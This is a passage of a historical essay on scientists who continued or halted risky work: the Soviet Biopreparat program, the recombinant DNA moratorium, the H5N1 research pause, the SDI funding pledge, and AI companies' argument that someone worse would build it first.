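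The Soviet government secretly built a much larger program. Its main civilian arm was Biopreparat, founded in 1973 and officially a pharmaceutical agency. Alibek and Handelman (1999), in *Biohazard*, put the whole program at more than 60,000 people in the late 1980s, about half of them in Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, a Kazakh physician and army colonel, became its first deputy chief in 1988 and fled to the United States in 1992. His memoir and Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describe roughly these levels of knowledge:

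| Who | What officials told them | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Workers at the Omutninsk plant | The plant makes pesticides | How to make pesticides, which the plant really did |
| Students approached by recruiters | The job has to do with biological defense | Little, though some guessed the rest |
| New scientists | The Americans are breaking the treaty | That their own country was breaking it too |
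| Biopreparat's managers | The same | Most of the research, but not how leaders made the main decisions |
| Heads of the intelligence services | Nothing, since they supplied the story | Probably that the American program had ended |

Access to the program required a special "F clearance." Zilinskas writes that the program was even more secret than the nuclear one, because the treaty was about to make it illegal. Biopreparat's military staff posed as civilians, and Alibek carried two internal passports, only one of which showed his rank. He never told the driver who took him to secret meetings what they were about.

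Alibek met his recruiter in 1975, when he was a 25-year-old medical student in Siberia. The man said he worked for an organization attached to the Council of Ministers and that the job concerned biological defense. Alibek assumed this was not the whole truth but was too flattered to care. On graduation day he thought he was going to Moscow, but his letter of assignment gave only a post office box, which turned out to be in Omutninsk, a small town near Kirov.

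Groves mostly told his factory workers nothing, so they at least knew there was a secret. A pesticide worker at Omutninsk had a plausible and partly true explanation of his work. The scientists knew they were making weapons, but officials deceived them about what the enemy was doing, the one fact that was supposed to justify the work. This is the strongest form of compartmentalization, because a person could see through all the lies about his own work and still believe the lie about the enemy's.

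Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former Soviet bioweapons scientists, argues in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* that the secrecy also slowed the program by keeping specialists from learning from each other.

### "The Americans are lying"

At Omutninsk a KGB officer called the recruits in one at a time. He told Alibek that the Soviet Union and the United States had both signed a treaty against biological weapons, but that "we believe that the Americans are lying." Alibek replied that he believed it as well. The conversation took five minutes, and he says no official ever raised a question of ethics with him again.

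Zilinskas and the historian Milton Leitenberg interviewed former scientists from the program for a long history of it. All of the scientists had sat through KGB briefings like this, and some considered them a crude appeal to patriotism. If those scientists kept working without believing the briefings, they must have had a reason other than American cheating.

The suspicion had some basis. The United States had run a large program until 1969, and an army medical unit was still working at its old center, Fort Detrick in Maryland. Some Americans also suspected that the weapons work continued. When the Soviet health minister visited in 1972, he complained that the tour was superficial. In 1970 an American army journal published an article about weapons that would harm only some ethnic groups. Zilinskas suggests that Soviet officers read too much into it, because such an article in a Soviet journal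 would almost always have had official approval. Those hiding the Soviet program inside a pharmaceutical agency could also easily imagine Americans hiding one inside a drug company.

The American program had begun in much the same way. Alibek and Handelman write that during the Second World War the British and Canadians persuaded doubtful American officials by pointing to a growing German arsenal of germ weapons, though the German attacks they feared never came.

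Some of the people who spread the story of American cheating had other reasons for wanting a biological weapons program. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a young biochemist with access to Brezhnev, wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind after decades of official hostility to genetics. He supposedly said that nobody in the Party's Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine, but several scientists told him and Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and saw them as a way to get power and research funds. The program's general, Yefim Smirnov, also needed an argument for it. According to Igor Domaradsky, a Biopreparat scientist who later wrote about his work, some defense ministry officials thought biological weapons were useless because the country had so many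 nuclear ones. Smirnov could answer them by pointing to an American threat, and military intelligence routinely exaggerated such threats.

### Alibek visits the United States

In December 1991 the two governments let Soviet experts inspect four American sites. Alibek, one of the delegates, was well qualified because he had been in charge of hiding the Soviet program from foreign visitors since 1988. He had come to doubt the American threat, but he began to wonder again when intelligence officers showed the delegation satellite photographs of suspicious buildings. He also heard that Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, had told another delegate to bring back evidence of American weapons whatever he saw.

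One of the suspicious buildings at Fort Detrick contained a heap of gray powder. The Americans said it was salt for icy roads, and a Soviet colonel confirmed it by tasting it. Another delegate climbed on a laboratory bench and started taking down ceiling tiles. Fort Detrick had two anthrax specialists, while the Soviet program had two thousand. The layout at Dugway, in Utah, looked alarmingly like a Soviet weapons plant, but the doors had rusted. In a disused building in Arkansas, Alibek found a dusty notebook with entries from 1973. By then he was convinced that the Americans had ended their program, but the officers were still suspicious enough that one of them climbed a water tower to check what it was.

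The delegation's report contained no proof of an American weapons program. Kalinin and a colleague attached a summary claiming that it did, and the military recommended that offensive research continue. Kalinin's accusation that the Americans were cheating was a rationalization, because he misrepresented the evidence when it didn't support the accusation.

Alibek resigned, and he calls the summary the last straw. The visit probably destroyed what remained of his belief, but he had other reasons to leave, so he is not simply a man who stopped when his reason for the work proved false. He had lobbied to close the program before the trip, and after the failed coup of August 1991 he had ordered his own institute's weapons instructions destroyed. He had kept working, and concealing the work, while he had doubts. By the time he resigned, the Soviet Union no longer existed, he felt like a foreigner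 in Russia, and people with his connections were getting rich in business. On the last day in Washington, he had asked an American official, half joking, whether he could find a job there.

### How far to trust the defectors

Nearly everything known about Biopreparat comes from former staff who later talked. The archives are closed and Russia has made it a crime to disclose the program, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. In about a decade of work, Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed only about a dozen of its former scientists, none of whom had a high enough clearance to know for certain how the military planned to use the weapons.

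The broad outline is well established. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first defector, described the program to the British in 1989, three years before Alibek left, and in 1992 President Yeltsin publicly admitted that it had existed and had broken the treaty. The KGB briefings are also well supported, because every interviewee remembered them. Other details are less certain. Pasechnik said a memorandum from Ovchinnikov had persuaded the leadership, but he knew of it only from friends. Alibek dates the decision to set up Biopreparat to 1973, while Zilinskas dates it to a secret order of 1971. Alibek only inferred, though reasonably, that the most senior officials must have known the truth about the Americans.

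The witnesses are also less independent than they look. Sergei Popov, a former department chief in the program who moved to the West, is often cited alongside Alibek, but Alibek told NOVA that the two were friends and worked together. Defectors also have their own interests. Alibek's *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (1998), a statement to Congress, lists his job as a program manager at Battelle, an American research contractor, and he wrote his memoir to warn that Western defenses were dangerously weak. This is a reason to be careful with his claims about how great the danger was, but less of a reason to doubt passages that embarrass him. In one, he describes a 1988 meeting where he and three colonels worked out how to arm missiles with disease agents, and says he can't remember giving a moment's thought to the millions of people they would kill.

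### Why they stayed

Coercion explains more in the Soviet case than it does at Livermore. Under Stalin, the secret police arrested microbiologists and made them work in prison laboratories. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police and the bomb project, ordered Sakharov's transfer to the Installation, and refusing would have been dangerous. But Sakharov refused to join the Communist Party and told a KGB general that he condemned the mass arrests, and Tamm went back to academic work in Moscow after the 1953 test. Zilinskas notes that some of the imprisoned microbiologists willingly stayed at the same institutes after their release, so fear can't explain why they remained.

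Privilege mattered to Alibek, who earned as much as a government minister and says the status was worth more than the money. It seems to have mattered less to Sakharov, who gave almost all his savings to a cancer hospital and the Red Cross after he lost his post. If Ovchinnikov was right that the state would pay for weapons but not for drugs, a young geneticist who wanted modern equipment also had few other places to work.

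Patriotism is harder to separate from rationalization. Both men sincerely believed that their country was in danger, and Sakharov had better grounds for it. The Americans did have the hydrogen bomb, while the American biological weapons that Alibek was trying to match had not existed for years. But both men could have been sincere and still stayed for other reasons. Sakharov fought hardest against a test that he thought did nothing for the country's defense, which suggests that he did judge the work by whether it served defense, even if he did not leave when his superiors ignored that standard. Alibek went on working after he had stopped believing in the program.

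The end of the Soviet Union does not show why the other scientists had stayed in the biological weapons program, because the money disappeared along with much of the old coercion. Yeltsin banned offensive research in April 1992, and scientists who had stayed because they were afraid could leave. But the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* reports that thousands of the program's scientists ended up with too little work or none, so it is impossible to tell who would have left a laboratory that was still paying them.

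## Researchers who paused or refused: genetics, bird flu and missile defence

Rotblat, Woodruff and Alibek each quit alone, and their colleagues carried on. Researchers in three other fields acted together. Geneticists paused some experiments in 1974, as did influenza researchers in 2012, and both pauses held until the researchers agreed to end them. In 1985, university physicists began refusing money from Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Far more people joined this refusal than the pauses, but SDI continued.

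### The Berg letter

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join DNA from different species and called the result recombinant DNA. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was working with genes from a tumor virus when a colleague, Robert Pollack, objected. Pollack feared that the genes might get into *E. coli*, a human gut bacterium that most laboratories used. Berg had no plans to put them there, but he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, so he held off, though nobody had ordered him to. His concern about safety determined what he did, so it is a justification in the sense used here.

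In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others showed that recombinant DNA could multiply inside bacteria. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and the Academy's president asked Berg to do this. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One might have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other involved DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer. They asked only for caution with a third kind, which used DNA from animals.

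The letter's 11 signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk," and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments. Two signatories, Cohen and Boyer, had more to lose from a delay than almost anyone. The group asked scientists to wait until they had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. It also asked for an international meeting early the next year, so anyone who joined the pause could expect a decision within months.

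Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed the moratorium, which it calls the first voluntary one in the history of science. That claim can only apply to research that others could see. The Soviet government had set up Biopreparat shortly before, and outsiders could not check what its geneticists were doing. Academic scientists had little to gain by breaking the moratorium, because they get credit by publishing, and a paper would have exposed them.

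### Asilomar and the rules that followed

About 150 scientists from several countries, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. After four days, most of the scientists agreed that recombinant DNA work should resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded the vast majority of these projects, issued the rules in July 1976. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more containment it needed, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and showers on the way out. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria that would rarely survive outside a laboratory.

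This met the second of the letter's two conditions. Nobody had yet shown that the experiments were safe, but scientists had agreed on ways to contain them. Within a few years experience showed that the dangers were minimal, and NIH could relax the guidelines because they allowed for amendment. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing them with a policy covering all biological hazards (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

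No federal law required anyone to follow the guidelines. The National Library of Medicine attributes the guidelines' success partly to scientists' sense of professional obligation and their familiarity with guidance from NIH committees. Oppenheimer had used scientists' professional identity to explain why they could not stop, but in this case it helped them stop. NIH could also withhold grants, so even scientists who felt no obligation had good reason to comply.

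The geneticists did not give up much. Seven months passed between the letter and Asilomar, though some experiments had to wait longer. The researchers could do other work in the meantime. Stanford and the University of California applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

Critics have objected that Asilomar left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The organizers concentrated on accidental hazards to health, as the letter had. Leaving out weapons looks especially bad in hindsight, because the Soviet Union was building biological weapons at the time. Critics also objected to who made the decisions. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

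The narrow agenda probably helped the meeting reach agreement in four days. If the participants had also had to settle the ethics of human genetics, the moratorium might have collapsed before they agreed. But this doesn't justify leaving out the public. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier experiments while a panel of residents studied them. The panel recommended allowing the research with some extra precautions, so ordinary citizens could evidently reach a sensible decision about it.

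### Bird flu: a 60-day pause that lasted a year

H5N1 bird flu has killed many of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, announced that his team had made a form of the virus that could spread between ferrets. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had done related work. That December the US government, on the advice of its biosecurity board, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish only the main conclusions of the two studies, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012).

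On January 20, 2012, the two teams and other leading influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. The pause covered research that would make highly dangerous H5N1 viruses spread more easily among mammals, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). Both team leaders were among the 39 signatories of *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012).

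Unlike Berg, who had doubted that his own experiment was safe, the influenza researchers insisted that their laboratories were safe and secure, The Independent reported. They stopped because the public was worried and governments wanted time to discuss the research. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reports that Michael Osterholm, a member of the biosecurity board, called the pause a very positive step but said it was "overambitious" to expect an international plan in 60 days.

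The researchers did extend it. By October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that anyone with approval from their government and institution should resume work. They said some countries had met the conditions for safe research and others were close. But the countries did not agree on those conditions. Fouchier and colleagues noted that Canada required the highest level of containment, while advisers to the Dutch government accepted an enhanced version of the level below.

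The pause ended in January 2013, having lasted about six times as long as planned. Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium* reported that scientists in the Netherlands, Canada, China and elsewhere could resume work, while laboratories in the United States or with American funding were still waiting for a government decision. Continuing the pause until every country was ready would have delayed researchers whose governments had already approved the work.

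*Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, the letter ending the pause, said the pause had met its aims in some countries and nearly met them in others. It also argued that a virus able to spread among mammals might emerge in nature, so the benefits of studying one outweighed the risks. This is a version of the replacement argument in which nature is the "someone worse." It may be a good argument for doing the research, but it was just as good a year earlier, so it can't explain why the researchers resumed when they did. The difference was that several governments had since decided on rules.

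Some critics called the pause public relations. They had a point, because both teams had already finished the disputed experiments, and their papers came out in full while the pause was still in force. The signatories also gave up only one line of research for a year. But they kept the pause going for ten months beyond the 60 days they had promised, which they didn't need to do if they only wanted good publicity.

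### The government takes over

The government imposed the next American pause in October 2014, after mishaps with anthrax and other pathogens at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a system for reviewing such projects individually.

Withholding money affects only people who want it. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that the United States has no general law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. A program restricting certain pathogens and toxins is a partial exception, but otherwise federal policy generally does not regulate privately funded research.

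The government wrote stricter rules in 2024, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), requiring officials to revise or replace the rules within 120 days. It also called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research," meaning research that makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful in certain ways. The replacement came out on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late, and the suspension continued in the meantime.

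The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is much tougher than anything the scientists imposed on themselves. It permanently bans federal funding for research that meets its definition of dangerous, and an independent body must review borderline projects. If a project unexpectedly turns out to meet the definition, the scientist must stop work immediately and report it within 24 hours. Scientists who fail to recognize and report this can lose their grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years, and so can their institutions. The reviewers may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say the rules don't apply to their work.

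In effect, the government has told every federally funded biologist in writing when to stop. According to the policy, however, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law. The policy also generally doesn't prohibit research done only on computers.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) makes lifting the suspension depend on administrative steps. Projects the agency has flagged can move forward once agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review body, and no one will judge the projects under the new rules before then. NIH expected the guidance within 120 days, or by mid-November. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed the projects as paused.

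Scientists disagree about whether the policy will make anyone safer. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology says the policy's broad definitions would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, gave the 2024 rules an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024) but was less sure about their replacement. In the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, he says it could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, depending on how officials apply it.

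### The pledge against "Star Wars"

In 1985 the science office of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars," was recruiting university scientists. That May at Cornell, David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student, started a campaign against taking the money. In June, Physics Today reported, they began circulating a petition whose signers promised neither to seek nor to accept SDI funds. The physicist David Mermin argued that ordinary disclaimers would not be enough, because Congress would take every application for funding as a sign that scientists endorsed the program, whatever the applicant privately believed.

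By October most of Princeton's physics and mathematics professors had signed the petition, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reports that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by May 1986, including majorities in 59 physics departments. Steven Weinberg and several other Nobel laureates signed. According to Optics & Photonics News' *30, 20 and 10 Years Ago in OPN*, 57 percent of professors in the country's top 20 physics departments signed. In Britain, hundreds of scientists made a similar pledge, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*.

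It's hard to know how much the signers gave up. A theorist who would never have applied for SDI money lost nothing by refusing it, and nobody counted how many signers would have applied. Others stood to lose funding. The Defense Department was giving universities almost as much research money as the National Science Foundation was, and Donald Hicks, a Defense undersecretary, told the Senate that he wasn't interested in funding people who spoke out against the department's aims. A physicist who signed might have worried about losing other Defense Department grants.

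Other scientists wanted the money. By August 1985, three months into the campaign, academics had sent the SDI office close to 2,000 applications, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' stirs debate at colleges*. Some applicants thought the money would advance basic research, and others were so short of funds that they saw no other way to keep going. Even at Cornell, an electrical engineer was using SDI money to grow semiconductor crystals, Charles reported in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*. The engineer saw it as a way to pay for his research, not as a way to shoot down missiles.

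Some researchers could have signed the pledge and broken it without knowing that their money came from the military. Science for the People, an activist magazine, reported in 1988 that dozens of new research centers were passing military contracts on to universities, including some that barred secret or military work on campus. One center in Houston split programs into classified and unclassified parts and sent the unclassified parts to its member universities. According to the magazine, contractors rewrote the contracts so often that many professors and students did not realize they were working for the Pentagon.

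The replacement argument was therefore correct about the research, because another scientist would take the money that one physicist refused. But the pledge was also meant to deny SDI prestige, which was harder to replace. An unknown engineer could do the work that Weinberg refused to do, but could not give SDI the prestige of his name. The pledge's text, as the American Physical Society reproduces it, says that participation would lend an institution's name to a dubious program while the government was seeking support in Congress.

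Congress gave SDI $3.5 billion for 1987, about a third less than the $5.35 billion Reagan had requested, according to Physics Today. The pledge may have helped, but Congress was also worried about the deficit and arms control, and nobody can say how much of the cut was due to the physicists. The program continued until 1993, when the Clinton administration renamed it and narrowed its goals. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved, and the United States had not built a space-based shield.

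Some people who had doubts about SDI also criticized the pledge. Jack Ruina, an MIT engineer, was deeply concerned about the program's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged extreme caution about restraining university research or putting pressure on colleagues. A graduate student in a department where most of the professors had signed might well have felt some pressure.

The pledge also did not reflect what most physicists thought about the research itself. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid for a survey of 549 randomly chosen physicists. They called the program a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 percent, and opposition was strongest among those who said they knew the most about it. But they supported basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21 percent. Many evidently thought that studying missile defense was fine as long as nobody deployed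 it, a view similar to the one many scientists at Chicago held about the atomic bomb in 1945.

### Who could afford to stop

The professors who signed kept their jobs. But scientists at government and industrial laboratories who opposed SDI usually had little control over where their funding came from. Physics Today noted that for some of them, taking the pledge might amount to promising to resign. Instead, they wrote a letter asking Congress to limit the program. Its sponsors included J. Carson Mark, who had led theoretical work at Los Alamos for many years.

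This difference may explain a good deal about why work continued at the weapons laboratories. Berg could put one experiment aside and do another, but a Livermore designer who objected to designing warheads had to find other work. Designers may therefore have stopped less often than professors, even if their work troubled them just as much. The AI company staff who asked in 2026 for tools to slow development are also employees, and most of them can't choose what their company trains.

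The funder's position also mattered. NIH supported the geneticists' pause and could punish anyone who ignored the rules that followed. The SDI office wanted the physicists to fail and had money for anyone who disagreed with them. Simon Worden, special assistant to the head of SDI, said that only a small percentage of technical people and engineers had signed the pledge and that very little SDI research was basic research. If he was right, support for the pledge was strongest among the people the program needed least.

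Both voluntary pauses also required much less of researchers than the pledge did. Geneticists who thought the experiments were safe could agree to wait because they expected to be back at work soon, and they were. Nobody knows whether they would have kept waiting if the Asilomar conference had recommended extending the pause, or if early evidence had shown that the experiments were dangerous.

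## AI companies founded on the claim that someone worse would build it first

Unlike the geneticists who paused in 1974, OpenAI's founders expected somebody worse to overtake them if they waited. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup funder Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not." If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI." That February he had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

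### Someone other than Google

The email became public through a lawsuit between Musk and Altman. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects it with others from the company's early years. The founders wrote the first of these emails before they had a company to defend, but the collection is selective because it includes only emails released in the lawsuit or on OpenAI's own blog.

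In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people decide how to use it for the good of the world. Researchers would get shares in Y Combinator's startups, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. In November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

The founders announced OpenAI on December 11, 2015. That morning Altman had heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was about to make his recruits huge counteroffers, and he asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February, when the company was ten weeks old, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress." He wanted OpenAI to work with urgency and produce something significant within six to nine months to show that it was serious.

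The emails from OpenAI's first year are much more about recruitment than about why OpenAI would be safer than Google. Musk feared concentrated power and objected to what he called DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy." OpenAI first planned to address this by spreading the technology widely. In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted warned Musk that this might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, conceded that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything could help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, though sharing helped recruitment in the meantime. Nobody in the exchange asked whether a second well-funded laboratory would make the first work faster.

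OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence the technology's effect on society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

In 2021 Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues. Anthropic presented itself as a safer alternative to OpenAI, which Altman had proposed as a safer alternative to Google.

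Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its rules for handling catastrophic risks, clearly states the replacement argument. Anthropic writes that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would determine how fast everyone moved, and the careful ones would no longer be able to study how to make AI safe. Anthropic also repeats an argument from its 2023 announcement of the first version, in which it hoped that competitors would copy its standards and start a "race to the top."

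OpenAI's leaders now put more weight on the benefits. On November 30, 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, citing scientific discovery, new treatments and national security. They also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They still worry about concentrated power, but now say that commercial competition helps prevent it. In its charter, OpenAI had worried that competition late in development would leave no time for safety precautions. The two positions are compatible, since competition can spread power while also making everyone careless.

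### When taking part lowers the risk

Suppose a rival will build a dangerous system if we stay out. Let R be the chance of catastrophe if the rival leads, and U the chance if we lead. Let q be the chance that our taking part puts us in the lead instead of the rival, and d the risk that one more competitor adds, for instance by making everybody hurry. If we stay out, the risk is R. If we take part, it is

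qU + (1 − q)R + d, which equals R − q(R − U) + d.

Taking part therefore lowers the risk only if **q(R − U) > d**.

If q = 0.2, R = 0.25 and U = 0.15, the gain from taking part, q(R − U), is 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

| Risk added by one more competitor (d) | Risk if we stay out | Risk if we take part | Effect of taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
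| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 | Lowers risk by 1 percentage point |
| 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.26 | Raises risk by 1 percentage point |

Being much safer than the rival helps little if we probably won't lead. In this example, we are 10 percentage points safer but have only a one-in-five chance of leading, so the answer depends on whether d is above or below 2 points. I doubt anyone could estimate d that precisely, and the company is badly placed to try because much of d comes from how other companies respond, such as DeepMind's counteroffers.

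Companies can also misjudge how careful they are. If our real U is 0.21, the gain falls to 0.008, and taking part raises the risk even when d is only 0.01. A company has to believe it is careful to make the argument, so it seems more likely to overestimate its care than to underestimate it.

The formula also assumes that only the leader's safety matters. Goedecke explains that many AI researchers believe this because they expect the first AI that can improve itself to get ahead so quickly that its makers could stop everyone else's research. If so, building a safe system first protects the world from the unsafe one. But if progress is gradual, the rival may still build its own dangerous system six months later, and nobody could prevent it. R and U are then closer together than the company thinks, because the company's lead removes only part of the danger from the rival.

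The premise that somebody will build it anyway matters even more. Altman stated it in one line in 2015. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian members of parliament that company leaders are scared of what they are building and would like somebody to defuse the race, but generally don't believe anyone can. In his testimony, published by openparliament.ca, he calls that belief a mistake, because the race depends on huge numbers of chips and the energy to run them, which governments could restrict. If he is right, a company should compare taking part with spending the same money and talent on getting everyone to stop, an option the formula omits.

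### Rivals who each claim to be safer

If three companies each put their own risk at 15 percent and the others' at 25 percent, they can't all be right. If the true figure is 20 percent for each of them, it makes no difference who leads, and the second and third companies only add risk, d. If d is 1 point for each, their arrival raises the total from 20 to 22 percent, while all three sincerely believe they are reducing it. Soviet and American weapons scientists had a similar problem, since each side portrayed the other as worse.

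For the argument to work, a company only has to be safer than the one it displaces. If three companies' risks are 10, 15 and 25 percent, the second does good by overtaking the third and harm by overtaking the first. One company might also be less likely to lose control of its AI, and another less likely to use it to seize power. More than one could then be partly right to call itself the safest, but each could also pick the standard by which it looks best.

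The better reply is that a careful company can do good without leading, by changing what its rivals and governments do. Let s be the amount by which the company lowers the risk when the rival leads. The condition becomes q(R − U) + (1 − q)s > d. In the bad case above, with d = 0.03, taking part is worthwhile if s is more than 0.0125. Taking part can therefore be justified without a good chance of winning, even if the company makes its rivals only slightly safer. But s can be negative if the company teaches its rivals how to build better models or gives them an excuse to be less careful.

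Anthropic has some evidence that it has influenced others for the better. When it rewrote its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. California, New York and the European Union have since started to require companies to publish such frameworks. This is Anthropic's account of its own influence, and the others might have acted anyway. Anthropic's 2023 announcement also credits ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models and was not competing to build frontier AI, with originating the framework. However, a company that had adopted the framework probably had an easier time persuading other companies than ARC Evals would have had alone.

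### Carlsmith joins Anthropic

An employee who makes the replacement argument is making a different claim from the company's. The company has to compare the world with and without it, while the employee can take the company's existence as given and ask only who would otherwise do the job. The company could therefore make the world more dangerous while a particular employee makes it safer.

In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was moving to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI, Claude, after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that the technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He said Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing or playing an important role in that outcome, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk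 on everyone alive. He thought nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and the best plan he could describe was to get lucky or to have AIs solve the problem.

He also didn't think that medical and economic benefits, the most common defense of the work, currently justified the risk. In his view, the "only viable justifications" for trying to build superintelligence appealed to the possibility that someone else would build it anyway. He added that people can make this argument badly, for example by saying that others will build it and that they themselves want to be part of the action.

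Carlsmith thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, because it could do research on the most advanced models, share evidence of danger and support regulation. He also felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without it. But he thought this exercise was weakened by having to guess what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and he was wary of any story in which the company does good in ways that would cripple its business. He was less sure of his overall judgment than he wanted to be, but he said it was not decisive for him, because he knew people who seemed to be doing good inside institutions he thought were more likely than Anthropic to be harmful.

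One objection is that Anthropic should stop building AI because it would want every company to stop. Carlsmith replied that some competitors say they will continue whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's restraint would not be part of a shared policy. He supported a global halt until people understand the safety problem far better, and thought Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race even if no other company did.

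He did not say how he would know that day had come, and readers asked. One of them, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, quoted an interview in which Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, had answered a similar question. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he was unsure what the AI wanted, he would ask what a pause could accomplish. It might persuade governments and other companies to act, or they might laugh and carry on. His answer is sensible, but it is a poor condition for leaving, because someone who wants to continue can nearly always predict that a pause would not persuade others.

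Carlsmith was more definite about when he himself would leave. He would treat being unable to write publicly as much as he wanted as a strong reason to go, and if he decided that joining was a mistake, he hoped to admit it and quit. He also tried to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave. A commenter argued that someone judging whether training is safe should not lose a fortune by saying no. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, but he accepted company shares. He said he wanted the money partly to give away and partly for himself and his family, and might give up the shares later. In 2015, Altman planned to pay researchers in other companies' shares, which would have largely avoided this problem.

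One reader thought Carlsmith's essay made a complete case against working at Anthropic and then reached the opposite conclusion. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the same considerations differently. The essay alone can't settle which reader is right, but Carlsmith set down his reasons and some of his doubts before he started the job, which makes it much easier to check his judgment later. The first critic also pointed out that Carlsmith had passed over the alternative of working for an international treaty. Carlsmith had argued that companies can promote restraint from within, but had declined to discuss whether he could do more good elsewhere.

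### Does safety work inside these companies do harm?

Some critics think that even people who work only on safety make matters worse. Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that safety researchers cannot keep up with the growing complexity of the systems their colleagues are building. Ellen also argues that the researchers' discoveries help the company make more useful products, and that managers under competitive pressure can move them to other work. Their presence also makes the company look responsible, in Ellen's view, which helps it recruit idealistic researchers and lobby politicians.

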